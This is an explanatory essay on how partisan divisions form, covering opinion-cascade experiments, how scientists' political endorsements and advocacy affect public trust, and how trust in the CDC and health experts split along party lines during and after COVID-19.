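Group loyalty can explain why people keep to their party's position, but not how the party came to hold it. Luck may sometimes decide that. In an opinion cascade, later people follow earlier ones, so a few early choices settle the outcome. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, looked for such cascades by letting the same issues become political several times.

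Researchers recruited 2,271 Democrats and Republicans online and divided them at random into ten groups, or "worlds", of about 230 people. Everyone answered questions on 20 unfamiliar issues. These included proposals to ban cryptocurrencies and to use artificial intelligence to detect blackmail in email, according to Legally Sociable's *Sociology experiment shows how parties can flip positions* (2019).

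In two of the worlds, people answered without knowing how others had answered. In the other eight, they could see which party had been more likely to agree so far. The statement appeared in blue if a larger share of Democrats had agreed, in red if a larger share of Republicans had, and in purple if the shares were equal. Each answer updated the colour for the next person in that world. People did not know that other worlds existed.

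In the eight worlds with colours, 62% of answers matched the majority view of earlier participants from the same party. In the two worlds without colours, 51% did, which is about what chance would produce. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between the parties on an issue was about 10 points without colours and 29 with them. Among the rest, it was 8 points without colours and 21 with them.

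The parties often switched sides from one world to another. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans in at least one world and less supportive in at least one other. In one world, most Democrats agreed with a statement about students' character and most Republicans rejected it, but the reverse happened in four others. Someone who guessed that the party favouring an issue in one world would also favour it in another would have been wrong 49% of the time.

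Unrelated opinions also became linked. In one world, Republicans supported and Democrats opposed statements about great books, obedience and gasoline engines, and these positions were reversed for statements about robot lawyers and licensing jurors. People in that world might well invent a philosophy to tie these views together. But the links between opinions in one world explained only 3% of the pattern in another.

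Macy and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting how the parties would divide on an issue. The party gap among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone after them. The issue's intrinsic appeal, measured by the gap in the worlds without colours, correlated at only 0.18. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.43 for what seems to be the same correlation, without explaining the difference. Early answers were the better predictor on either figure, but the higher one would suggest that the content of the issue mattered more.

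### How two answers can reverse the parties

An example shows why the first answers matter so much. Suppose Democrats and Republicans take turns answering. The first two people see the statement in purple and answer as they please. After that, Democrats agree when the statement is blue and disagree when it is red, and Republicans do the opposite. The exception is the third Democrat, who dislikes the statement and rejects it whatever its colour.

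| Person | First run: colour and answer | Second run: colour and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat 1 | Purple, agrees | Purple, disagrees |
| Republican 1 | Purple, disagrees | Purple, agrees |
| Democrat 2 | Blue, agrees | Red, disagrees |
| Republican 2 | Blue, disagrees | Red, agrees |
| Democrat 3 | Blue, disagrees | Red, disagrees |
| Republican 3 | Blue, disagrees | Red, agrees |
| Democrat 4 | Blue, agrees | Red, disagrees |
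| Republican 4 | Blue, disagrees | Red, agrees |

In the first run, 75% of Democrats and no Republicans agree, while in the second, all Republicans and no Democrats agree. The last six people are the same in both runs and follow the same rules, so the first two answers account for the whole difference. Democrat 3 answers independently in the first run, but this does not change the colour, because 67% of the Democrats who have answered by then agree and no Republicans do.

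Real participants copied their party much less reliably than this, but the colours made a lead hard to reverse. Someone who saw blue could not tell whether Democrats were ahead by 1 point or by 50, so a narrow lead influenced people as much as a wide one. Macy and colleagues chose this design partly because, in an earlier experiment on music downloads, songs that had become popular through early luck drifted back towards the popularity they had among people who chose independently. They argue that colours are also more realistic, since voters usually know which party supports a policy but not by how much. That is probably right, but the design would tend to preserve early accidents.

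A cascade does not always set the parties against each other. *Dynamics of Affective Polarization* (2024) describes a mathematical model of people who copy their own party and avoid what the other party does. Even when support starts equal in both parties, the model can end with the parties on the same side, on opposite sides, or each split evenly. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* adds that differences that arise by chance grow when people associate mainly with others like themselves, as they do outside an experiment.

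### When the content of an issue matters more

In a second experiment, Macy and colleagues made people think harder about the issues. They turned the survey into a game in which 2,310 new participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. They saw the same colours as before, but then had to choose an explanation for their party's position and make a prediction before giving their own opinion.

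The researchers expected the prize to strengthen the influence of earlier answers, but that influence weakened. In the worlds with colours, 38% of predictions went against what earlier participants had said. The parties still divided, and sometimes took different sides in different worlds, but the first ten answers now predicted the outcome less well (a correlation of 0.42) and intrinsic appeal predicted it better (0.69). Having to explain a party's position apparently drew people's attention to what the statement meant. Early accidents therefore seem to matter most when people take their party's position without asking why the party holds it.

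The choice of issues also gave chance more influence. Macy and colleagues tested issues beforehand and picked ones on which people had weak opinions and the parties hardly differed. No company stood to lose money, no church or union had taken a position, and participants saw no news or advertising. Macy and colleagues do not claim that chance explains opinions on subjects such as abortion, where people have strong religious or moral commitments. Their experiments show that chance can produce a party division, but not how often it does.

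The experiments may understate social influence in some ways. Participants never met, so nobody risked a friendship by disagreeing. They also saw only the answers of ordinary people, whereas in real politics well-known leaders with millions of followers are often the first to take a position. But leaders rarely choose their positions at random, because they have to consider the groups whose support they need.

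Climate change was unfamiliar to most voters in the 1980s, so a few early positions could have had a large effect. Some of these depended partly on luck. Al Gore might never have taken up the subject if he had not attended Roger Revelle's lectures as a student. Coal and oil companies' opposition did not depend on luck in that way.

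## How experts' own political conduct affects trust in them

Scientists can decide whether to endorse a candidate, join a march or call for a new law, though they cannot choose which companies oppose them or which politicians take up their cause. People who see such political activity by scientists as partisan may trust them less on questions of fact.

### What a warning tells the audience

Some loss of trust is reasonable, because a warning means little if the expert would have given it whatever the evidence showed. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. A neutral expert warns about it with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not, while a partisan expert always warns. The listener cannot tell which kind of expert is speaking, but thinks that 80% of experts are neutral. The probability of hearing a warning is then:

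if the danger is real: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92

if it is not: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28

Bayes' rule gives the listener's belief after the warning:

(0.3 × 0.92) ÷ (0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.28) = 0.276 ÷ 0.472 ≈ 58%

If the listener thinks that only 30% of experts are neutral, the two probabilities become 0.97 and 0.73. The warning raises belief to 0.291 ÷ 0.802 ≈ 36%, compared with 79% if all experts were neutral. A neutral expert with the same evidence therefore has less influence when colleagues behave like partisans.

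The warning also makes the listener less confident that the expert is neutral. The listener expected a neutral expert to warn with a probability of 34% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) and a partisan to warn with certainty. After the warning, the chance that this expert is neutral falls from 80% to (0.8 × 0.34) ÷ 0.472, or about 58%. For a listener who already thought the danger 90% likely, it would fall only to about 77%. People who doubted the danger beforehand therefore have more reason to suspect the expert, even if they reason without bias towards their own group.

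People seem to judge experts partly by what the experts conclude. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked 847 Americans to imagine different levels of agreement among climate scientists, from 50% to 99%. For each extra percentage point of agreement, belief in human-caused climate change rose by 0.24 points on average. Participants also rated the scientists who agreed as more skilled, by 0.15 points, and more biased, by 0.11 points. Democrats and Republicans changed their views in broadly similar ways. The bias result is less certain than the skill result because it did not appear in one of the follow-up experiments. Another group read a paragraph about how scientific institutions limit bias, but it did little to make climate scientists seem less biased.

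### Endorsing a candidate

In 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Scientific American* also endorsed Biden, its first endorsement of any candidate. To test how such endorsements affect trust, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) surveyed 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half, chosen at random, read a summary of *Nature*'s endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then compared the answers of the 3,885 who supported Biden or Trump.

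Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who did not. They rated the journal 0.85 standard deviations lower on being well informed and 0.63 lower on impartiality. Biden supporters' ratings were at most 0.11 higher. The gap between the two groups doubled on impartiality and became three and a half times as large on being well informed.

The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 23% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who had not. They could choose articles from the Mayo Clinic or news websites instead, so they did not necessarily go without the information.

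Reading about *Nature*'s endorsement had no detectable effect on which candidate people thought would handle the pandemic better or make better use of science. Zhang did not measure votes, but an endorsement that doesn't change these opinions is unlikely to win many.

It is less certain that the endorsement damaged trust in other scientists. Trump supporters who read about it trusted American scientists in general less, by about 0.15 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed the same data and confirmed the loss of trust in the journal, but found weaker evidence for the loss of trust in scientists in general. Participants' belief in human-caused climate change did not measurably change, although Zhang reminded them of the endorsement just before asking about it.

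Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* had endorsed Biden lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who were already sure it had. This suggests that people were learning something new about the journal, like the listener in the example, and not just reacting to a mention of Biden.

The experiment shows how an endorsement can affect people who hear about it, but many Americans never heard about this one. Zhang questioned people only once, so the effect may have faded afterward. The summary also included *Nature*'s criticism of Trump, which might have reduced trust in the journal even without an endorsement.

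### Political posts and marches

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, used a language model to classify Twitter posts by 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary American users. The share was 65% in the social sciences and 38% in medicine. These figures exclude academics who did not use Twitter and include anyone who took a side in even one post over the seven years, so they do not show that nearly half of academics regularly comment on politics.

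Alabrese and colleagues showed 1,704 Americans five profiles of invented scientists, each with a short biography and a real Twitter post, and asked them to rate the scientists' credibility from 0 to 10. The table compares each political profile with the neutral one.

| Scientist's profile | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
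| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

A repeat of the experiment with 2,000 other people gave almost the same results. Participants mostly gave lower ratings to scientists from the other political side, but Republicans also rated the strongly Republican scientist lower than the neutral one. Some people may therefore dislike strong political views in a scientist even when they share them.

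The large penalty for the strong Republican came mainly from Democrats. This does not prove that Democrats are less tolerant, because the posts were real and may have differed in tone and accuracy as well as in politics. The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect of a single post, because participants knew almost nothing else about the scientists. People who follow a real scientist see many posts, most of them about other things.

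In April 2017, early in Trump's first term, scientists and their supporters rallied across the United States in the March for Science. Motta (2018), in *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, surveyed the same people three days before the march and two days after it. Liberals came to see scientists more favourably and conservatives less favourably, but opinions of scientific research hardly changed.

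Other news during those five days may have contributed to the change, and two days is too short to show whether it lasted. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans Divided on Whether Recent Science Protests Will Benefit Scientists’ Causes* (2017), Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect the marches to increase public support for science.

### Recommending a policy

Scientists who recommend policies seem to lose much less trust. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. In some versions the scientist only described the evidence, while in others he urged action on climate change or argued for a particular policy. He seemed just as credible when he called for lower emissions from coal power plants as when he described the evidence. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear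 power plants. One of the researchers describes the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*.

Advocacy can even increase a scientist's credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), 996 Dutch adults read either a neutral or an advocating version of a text about replacing garden paving with plants. The advocating scientist seemed slightly more credible, mainly because readers thought he cared more about society. However, the proposal was uncontroversial, and the advocating version did not make readers feel more called to act.

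Van Sebille and colleagues also cite a survey by Viktoria Cologna and others, in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies. Advocacy made a scientist seem less objective, but not less honest. Americans are more divided about how much weight scientists' policy views deserve. APS News (2024) reports that 58% of Democrats but only 26% of Republicans think scientists are usually better than other people at deciding policy on scientific issues.

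Zhang uses a scale of advocacy proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner to explain why these results differ from the effect of *Nature*'s endorsement. Statements higher on the scale depend more on the speaker's values and carry a greater risk of alienating people with other values. Supporting a policy is lower on the scale than telling people how to vote. Participants in Kotcher's experiment rated all of Wilson's statements as more scientific than political, which fits this explanation. In *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, Zhang adds that the endorsement results do not mean scientists must avoid every divisive issue.

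A less reassuring explanation is that Wilson may have had little trust left to lose among conservatives, who found him less credible than other participants did even when he only described the evidence. The researchers also did not test whether naming a party or a politician would have reduced trust in him.

Researchers know much less about experts who take up causes outside their field, as health workers did in June 2020 when they signed a letter supporting protests against racism. In theory, this should reduce trust more than advocacy within the field. A climate scientist's support for a carbon tax might follow from research on warming, but their view on abortion is evidence only of their politics. Some people therefore advise experts not to take up causes outside their field.

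The 128 scientists Alabrese and colleagues surveyed generally thought it acceptable to express political opinions online about their own field but not about other subjects. The public may not make this distinction as clearly. In the experiment with invented profiles, scientists seemed no more credible when their field matched the subject of their political post. But Alabrese and colleagues had not designed the experiment to test this, and participants may not have noticed whether the two matched.

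### Scientists' own party lean

Scientists who never mention politics can still seem partisan, because people have general beliefs about how scientists vote. *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists* (Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte, 2024) describes an experiment in which 199 Americans read about scientists at a research institute with either a liberal or a conservative reputation. Conservatives trusted the scientists at the liberal institute less than liberals did, and the pattern reversed for the conservative institute. This is evidence against the idea that conservatives distrust scientists regardless of the scientists' politics.

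Altenmüller and colleagues then asked 1,000 Americans about 20 academic disciplines. On average, participants saw every discipline as liberal or moderate. The more liberal they thought a discipline was, the more strongly conservatism correlated with distrust of it. Cause and effect could run either way, since people who already distrust a discipline may assume that its members are political opponents.

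American scientists do lean towards the Democrats. In a 2009 Pew survey, 55% of scientists called themselves Democrats and 6% Republicans. Kaurov, Cologna and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in American scientists' political donations and implications for trust in science*, used federal records of campaign donations to track this lean over time. From 1984 to 2000, about 40% of the money that college and university employees donated went to Republicans, but by 2021 the share was below 10%. Professors gave Republicans a smaller share than other employees did, about 5% in recent years, although the records do not allow separate figures for professors before 2002.

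This also happened outside universities. At ten large energy companies, the Republican share of scientists' and engineers' donations fell from 50% in 2008–2012 to 10% in 2018–2020, while executives continued to give far more to Republicans. But donors are more politically active than most scientists, and online fundraising has brought in many new small donors since 2000. The fall in the Republican share may therefore be steeper than the change in scientists' opinions.

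Kaurov and colleagues argue that scientists left the Republican Party because its leaders became hostile to science. They reject the reverse explanation, that Republicans lost trust in scientists because scientists had become Democrats. They point out that conservatives were already complaining about liberal bias in universities in the 1950s, long before scientists' donations shifted toward Democrats. But these complaints could also mean that academics already leaned left in ways that donations did not show.

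In *Larregue's Critique of Cofnas et al. (2017)*, Nathan Cofnas and colleagues suggest that scientific institutions lost conservatives' trust by campaigning for liberal causes, sometimes misrepresenting research in testimony to Congress or in court. The share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence in the scientific community fell from 49% in 1974 to 38% in 2010, while the share of liberals hardly changed.

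According to Cofnas and colleagues, conservatives' trust fell steadily, so the fall seems to have begun while academics were still giving a large share of their donations to Republicans. This supports Kaurov and colleagues on the effect of donations, but it does not rule out that campaigning had an effect. Cofnas and colleagues give examples of campaigning but do not measure how many conservatives heard about it. They also cite evidence that conservatives mainly distrust scientists who study harm to health and the environment. Those scientists may be more active in politics, but their findings also give governments reasons to regulate business, which many conservatives oppose anyway.

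Much of the partisan gap in trust may have little to do with scientists' conduct. Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, examined more than 50 years of surveys and found that the same groups, including religious people and people without college degrees, have consistently trusted scientists less. According to a Harvard Kennedy School summary, the partisan gap grew largely because many people from these groups moved towards the Republican Party, a process known as sorting.

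Sorting cannot explain why Zhang's participants trusted *Nature* less after reading one message, since nobody changed party during the survey. People may also have switched parties partly because they distrusted experts. Still, Schulman and colleagues' findings suggest that scientists could not have closed the gap in trust between Democrats and Republicans simply by avoiding politics. Democrats also think the gap is more than twice its actual size, so scientists, most of whom lean Democratic, may underestimate how much Republican trust they have to lose.

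### Choosing a role, and the cost of silence

In 2007, the political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles for experts. Suppose a government is deciding what to do about its coal power plants. A "pure scientist" publishes research on emissions and leaves others to use it. A "science arbiter" answers officials' factual questions, such as how much carbon dioxide the plants emit. An "issue advocate" argues for one choice, perhaps closing the plants. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" explains the likely results of several choices, such as closing the plants, taxing their emissions or capturing the carbon, and lets officials decide.

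Pielke accepts that experts may be advocates, but objects when they present their political preferences as following from the science alone. This hidden advocacy makes it harder for an audience to tell neutral experts from partisan ones. Van Sebille and colleagues describe earlier research which found that scientists lose trust when they try to persuade an audience that expected only information, but not when they are open about their motives.

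An essay in Asterisk argues that some climate scientists and campaigners have blurred this line. It criticises researchers for treating a scenario called RCP8.5 as the likely future, although the scenario assumed that each person would use about six times as much coal by 2100. It also criticises studies that estimate how much more likely climate change made a particular heat wave or flood, because a leading researcher in the field said this type of study was "originally suggested with the courts in mind". Research that is useful in court can still be sound, and the essay does not measure whether either practice reduced public trust. But if scientists exaggerate a danger, they give people a reason to discount later warnings.

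Experts can also lose trust when they keep to the facts. In another experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, a fictional economist posted about new research showing that certain policies harmed migrants' health. The post contained no political label, but Republicans rated this economist 12% less credible than one who posted about economic theory. Describing the economist as an "advocate for equality" added another 5% to the penalty, so the unwelcome finding hurt the economist's credibility more than the description did.

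*Science shouldn't be political* (2026) argues that scientists should avoid political involvement except in rare cases where the benefits to science outweigh the loss of public trust. This test leaves out benefits to the rest of society. If a scientist has good evidence that a law will cause many deaths, saying so may be worth a considerable loss of trust.

Silence can also make the remaining warnings less believable. In the earlier example, the listener thinks that 80% of experts are neutral. If neutral experts hold back half of their warnings for fear of seeming political, they warn with probability 0.45 when the danger is real and 0.05 when it is not. Partisans still always warn, so the listener hears a warning with probability 0.56 if the danger is real and 0.24 if it is not. If the listener knows about this caution, a warning raises their belief in the danger from 30% to only 50%, instead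 of 58%, because a larger share of warnings now comes from partisans.

Some scientists may be keeping quiet about politics because they overestimate how much trust they would lose by speaking. The scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected political posts to reduce trust by 30% on average, but the average reduction in the experiment was 16.6%.

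## How public health divided within months during COVID-19

In 2019, 70% of Republicans told Gallup that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that tracks diseases and advises the public about them, was doing an excellent or good job. By 2021, only 16% did (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*). During those two years, politicians disputed the experts' advice, the experts made mistakes and took political positions, and governments closed schools and businesses. The order of these events helps show how much each contributed to the drop.

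### Worry divided before trust did

The first reported American case of COVID-19 was on January 20, 2020. President Trump, other leading Republicans and conservative media at first dismissed the danger (Pickup, Stecula and van der Linden, *Novel Coronavirus, Old Partisanship*, 2020).

In February, Gallup found Democrats and Republicans about equally worried about catching the virus. By mid-March, 73% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were worried. In Marist polls, the gap in concern about the virus spreading in people's communities grew from 11 points in early February to 26 points in March, when 84% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were concerned. Concern rose in both parties over this period.

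Democrats were also responding to who was president. Their confidence in the government's ability to handle the outbreak fell from 75% to 43% between February and March, while Republicans' stayed at about 85%, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. poll shows growing worries about coronavirus* (2020).

Democrats and Republicans also behaved differently. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) surveyed 3,000 adults from March 20 to 23, as states were beginning to issue stay-at-home orders. It compared people of similar age, income, education and race in the same state and in similarly urban or rural areas. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to say they avoided contact with others, and 12 points more likely to say they avoided gatherings. Between people earning $150,000 and $50,000 a year, the differences were only 8 points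 and 1 point. Respondents may have exaggerated to match their party's attitude, but other researchers found similar differences in records of actual behaviour.

For a few weeks, Republicans worried much less than Democrats but still trusted the same experts. In April, 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC to provide reliable information on the virus, according to KFF (2020), a health policy research organisation. Similar shares of Republicans (77%) and Democrats (80%) trusted Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert.

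### Masks and the first protests

At the end of February 2020, the surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, saying they did not protect ordinary people and that hospital staff needed them. On April 3, the CDC advised people to wear cloth face coverings in public, because researchers had learned that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Changing the advice was reasonable, but officials had mixed a claim about whether masks worked with an effort to save scarce masks for hospital staff, which gave people a reason to doubt later claims.

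Trump announced the new advice himself and said he would not wear a mask. Republicans heard the experts' reversal and their leader's refusal at the same news conference, so the effects of the two are almost impossible to separate. By September, 36% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats told KFF that wearing a mask was harmful to health. Most people in both parties still said that masks helped limit the spread.

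By early April, most states had ordered residents to stay at home. On April 15, thousands of people drove to Michigan's capital to protest against the order there. Trump published guidelines for a gradual reopening the next day, but on April 17 he urged supporters on Twitter to "liberate" Michigan, Minnesota and Virginia, which all had Democratic governors. Many health experts criticised the protests because crowds could spread the virus.

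### The June letter and the schools

In late May, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against racism spread across the country. In early June, more than 1,000 health workers and others signed an open letter supporting the protests. The signers argued that racism damages health, so the risk of infection was not a reason for officials to oppose the protests. They recommended masks and distancing. They also said their support did not extend to protests against stay-at-home orders, and they linked those protests to white nationalism.

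The signers could point to the harm racism does to health. But the virus spreads the same way whatever people are protesting, and epidemiology cannot determine which cause is worth the risk. The letter is therefore a clear case of experts presenting a value judgement as a conclusion of their field. The parties also disagreed sharply about this cause, with 82% of Democratic voters and 25% of Republican voters calling racism a "big problem" in KFF's June poll.

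Reopening schools became a partisan issue a few weeks later. Nearly all schools had closed in March. In late June, the American Academy of Pediatrics urged districts to aim for pupils to return to classrooms. In July, Trump demanded that schools reopen and threatened to cut funding for those that did not. The academy then issued a joint statement with the two largest teachers' unions, saying that health agencies should base their recommendations on evidence, not politics. It did not change its advice on the value of classroom teaching.

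The two sides mostly agreed about the basic facts. In September, only 13% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats told KFF that children could not transmit the virus. They disagreed about how to weigh the risk of infection against lost schooling and parents' lost work. Health experts could estimate some of these harms, but had no special authority over how much each should count.

By then, Republicans had lost much of their trust in the experts. Between April and September, the share who trusted the CDC fell from 90% to 60%, and the share who trusted Fauci from 77% to 48%. Democrats' trust in the CDC also fell, to 74%, but their trust in Fauci rose to 86%. Republicans made an exception for Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus. In September, 70% of Republicans trusted her, compared with 44% of Democrats.

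### The Great Barrington Declaration

On October 4, 2020, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration. They proposed that people at low risk of dying return to normal life and build immunity through infection, while society concentrated on protecting the old and the sick. They signed it at a libertarian think tank in Massachusetts and met the US health secretary the next day.

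Other scientists replied in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that the plan was a "dangerous fallacy". They argued that nobody could shield vulnerable people while the virus spread freely, and that nobody knew how long immunity would last. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote privately to Fauci that the proposal came from "fringe epidemiologists" and needed a "quick and devastating published take down". When the email became public in 2021, the declaration's supporters cited it as evidence that officials had tried to suppress debate.

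As in the climate dispute, a think tank promoted scientists whose conclusions suited its politics. But Republican trust in the CDC had already fallen by 30 points before the Great Barrington Declaration appeared, so the declaration could not have caused the original split. It also combined a factual claim with a value judgement. Critics had the stronger argument about whether the plan was practical, and the arrival of vaccines two months later made delaying infections more valuable. But the declaration was right that closures had serious costs, and calling the scientists behind it "fringe" did not answer that point.

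### One vaccine programme, two presidents

The Trump administration paid for much of the work on COVID-19 vaccines and wanted one before the November 2020 election. In September, 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans worried that political pressure would make regulators approve a vaccine too soon. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, said she would not take Trump's word for its safety. Even so, Langer Research's *SEAN COVID 19 Survey Summary* (2020) reports that 50% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans said they would accept a free vaccine approved before the election. Republicans were therefore already less willing than Democrats to be vaccinated under Trump, so Joe Biden's later promotion of the vaccine cannot fully explain their reluctance.

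Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, and Biden took office the next month. By August 2021, 86% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had received at least one dose, according to the Pew Research Center. In September, Biden announced that large employers would have to require vaccination or regular testing, a rule the Supreme Court blocked in January 2022. As with the HPV vaccine, compulsion gave people a reason to object unrelated to safety, but the 26-point gap existed before Biden's announcement.

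### Deaths among Republicans and Democrats

*Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) examined whether Republicans and Democrats also died at different rates. It linked 538,159 deaths in Ohio and Florida from 2018 to 2021 to voter records from 2017. It used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people in each party, age group and county would have died without the pandemic, and counted deaths above that estimate as excess deaths.

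Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates before vaccines were open to all adults. From April to December 2021, deaths were 25.8% above the expected number among Republicans and 18.1% above it among Democrats, which made the Republican excess death rate 43% higher. The gap was largest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost disappeared in those with the highest.

This pattern fits a difference in vaccination rates, but Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what anyone had died of. Republicans and Democrats also differ in income, race, health insurance and existing illness. Those differences existed before vaccines were available, when there was no gap, but they may have mattered more once new variants arrived.

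The gap in excess death rates also varied by state and age. It came mainly from Ohio, and in Florida alone it was not statistically significant over the whole pandemic period. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. An earlier version of the study, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines became available at 10.4 points instead of 7.7, so the estimate depends partly on the method. National data point in the same direction. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* finds a consistent link between political views and death rates only after 2020.

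### Trust changes sides

Trump returned to office in 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, health secretary. Kennedy replaced the CDC's leaders and narrowed its routine vaccine recommendations. The government had recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases, and in January 2026 it cut that number to 11, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*. That November, the CDC's new director, Erica Schwartz, told a conference that staff morale was at an "all-time low", Government Executive reported.

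Democrats' trust in the agency fell sharply. The table compares results from Gallup, KFF, and *One Year In* (2026) by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation.

| Question about the CDC | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing an excellent or good job (Gallup) | 2024 | 65% | 19% |
| | September 2026 | 20% | 32% |
| Trust its health recommendations (Harvard and de Beaumont) | March 2025 | 92% | 63% |
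| | March 2026 | 34% | 67% |
| Trust it for reliable vaccine information (KFF) | January 2026 | 55% | About 40% |

Polls differ on which party now trusts the CDC more. KFF asks about vaccines, on which Republicans have more doubts. In its newest summary, from July 2026, similar shares of both parties trusted the agency for health information. Gallup asks people to rate the agency's performance, not whether they trust its advice. In early 2025, 63% of Republicans still trusted the CDC's recommendations, although few had rated its work highly a few months before. Republican trust therefore fell less than Gallup's figures suggest.

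Republicans' ratings of the CDC have not recovered either. Even with Trump's appointees in charge, only 32% think it is doing well, less than half the share in 2019. The figure should be much higher if people simply approved of whatever agency their own party ran.

The dispute has also reached older vaccines. In January 2026, KFF found that 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children. The figures for the once uncontroversial hepatitis B vaccine were 85% and 61%. At least three-quarters of each party were confident in the vaccines for polio and for measles, mumps and rubella, which the government still recommends for all children.

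People have kept much more trust in their own doctors. *Trump's health team has a trust issue* (Axios, 2025) reports that the share of Americans who trusted their doctor's health recommendations fell from 93% in June 2023 to 85% in January 2025. Among Republicans it was 84%, about the same as the share who trusted Trump (84%) and Kennedy (81%) on health. Doctors were still the most trusted source in both parties in July 2026. Patients know their doctors personally and can judge them by the care they receive, so they rely less on what politicians say about the profession.

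### What drove the split

Politicians' signals best explain how the partisan divide began. The gap in worry opened in February and March, before the mask reversal, the June letter or the argument over schools. Gadarian and colleagues found that differences in news habits, local deaths and local policy did not consistently account for it. They also cite research showing that Republicans worried more than Democrats about Ebola under Barack Obama, so Republicans do not always worry less about disease.

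Beliefs about treatments also followed politicians. In September 2020, 51% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug Trump had promoted, worked against COVID-19. But 90% of Republicans still trusted the CDC after Trump had been playing down the virus for weeks, so his early statements cannot have been enough to destroy that trust.

Trust fell between April and September, when experts were also making political judgements. The June letter could have damaged trust, as *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden did among Trump supporters who read about it in an experiment. But Trump and his staff began openly criticising Fauci in the same period, and KFF's polls were too far apart to separate the two effects. Republicans' continued trust in Birx suggests that they had not rejected government experts in general, but it does not show whether they were judging the experts'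 conduct or following the president's view of each one.

Errors by health officials probably explain some of the loss of trust in both parties. The CDC's first tests did not work properly, and its advice on masks changed. In March 2021 its director said that vaccinated people do not carry the virus, but by July the agency was asking many of them to wear masks indoors again because they could spread it. But errors alone would not make Democrats trust Fauci more. People who already distrusted officials may have taken a mistake as evidence of dishonesty, while others saw scientists correcting themselves.

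Restrictions also cost waiters and shop owners income, while office workers could often work from home. According to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, the virus hit Democratic-leaning cities first, and Republican counties suffered most only later. Many Republicans therefore lived under restrictions before they saw much illness nearby, which gave them a practical reason to think the response was excessive.

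The costs of restrictions explain less of the difference between individuals. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a study of 6,383 adults in which party predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did. However, people may also have objected to other costs, such as closed churches or their neighbours' hardships.

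### Why it happened faster than with climate change

The public took about a decade to divide over climate change, but only weeks to divide over how dangerous COVID-19 was and about five months over the experts. In 1990, the parties' supporters were less clearly divided, and few politicians talked about warming. By 2020, the parties were already far apart, and the president spoke about the virus on television almost every day. Opponents of restrictions also won a party's support without first spending years building up rival experts.

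Everyone also had to act on their opinion immediately. Neighbours cannot see what someone thinks about carbon dioxide, but they can see a mask.

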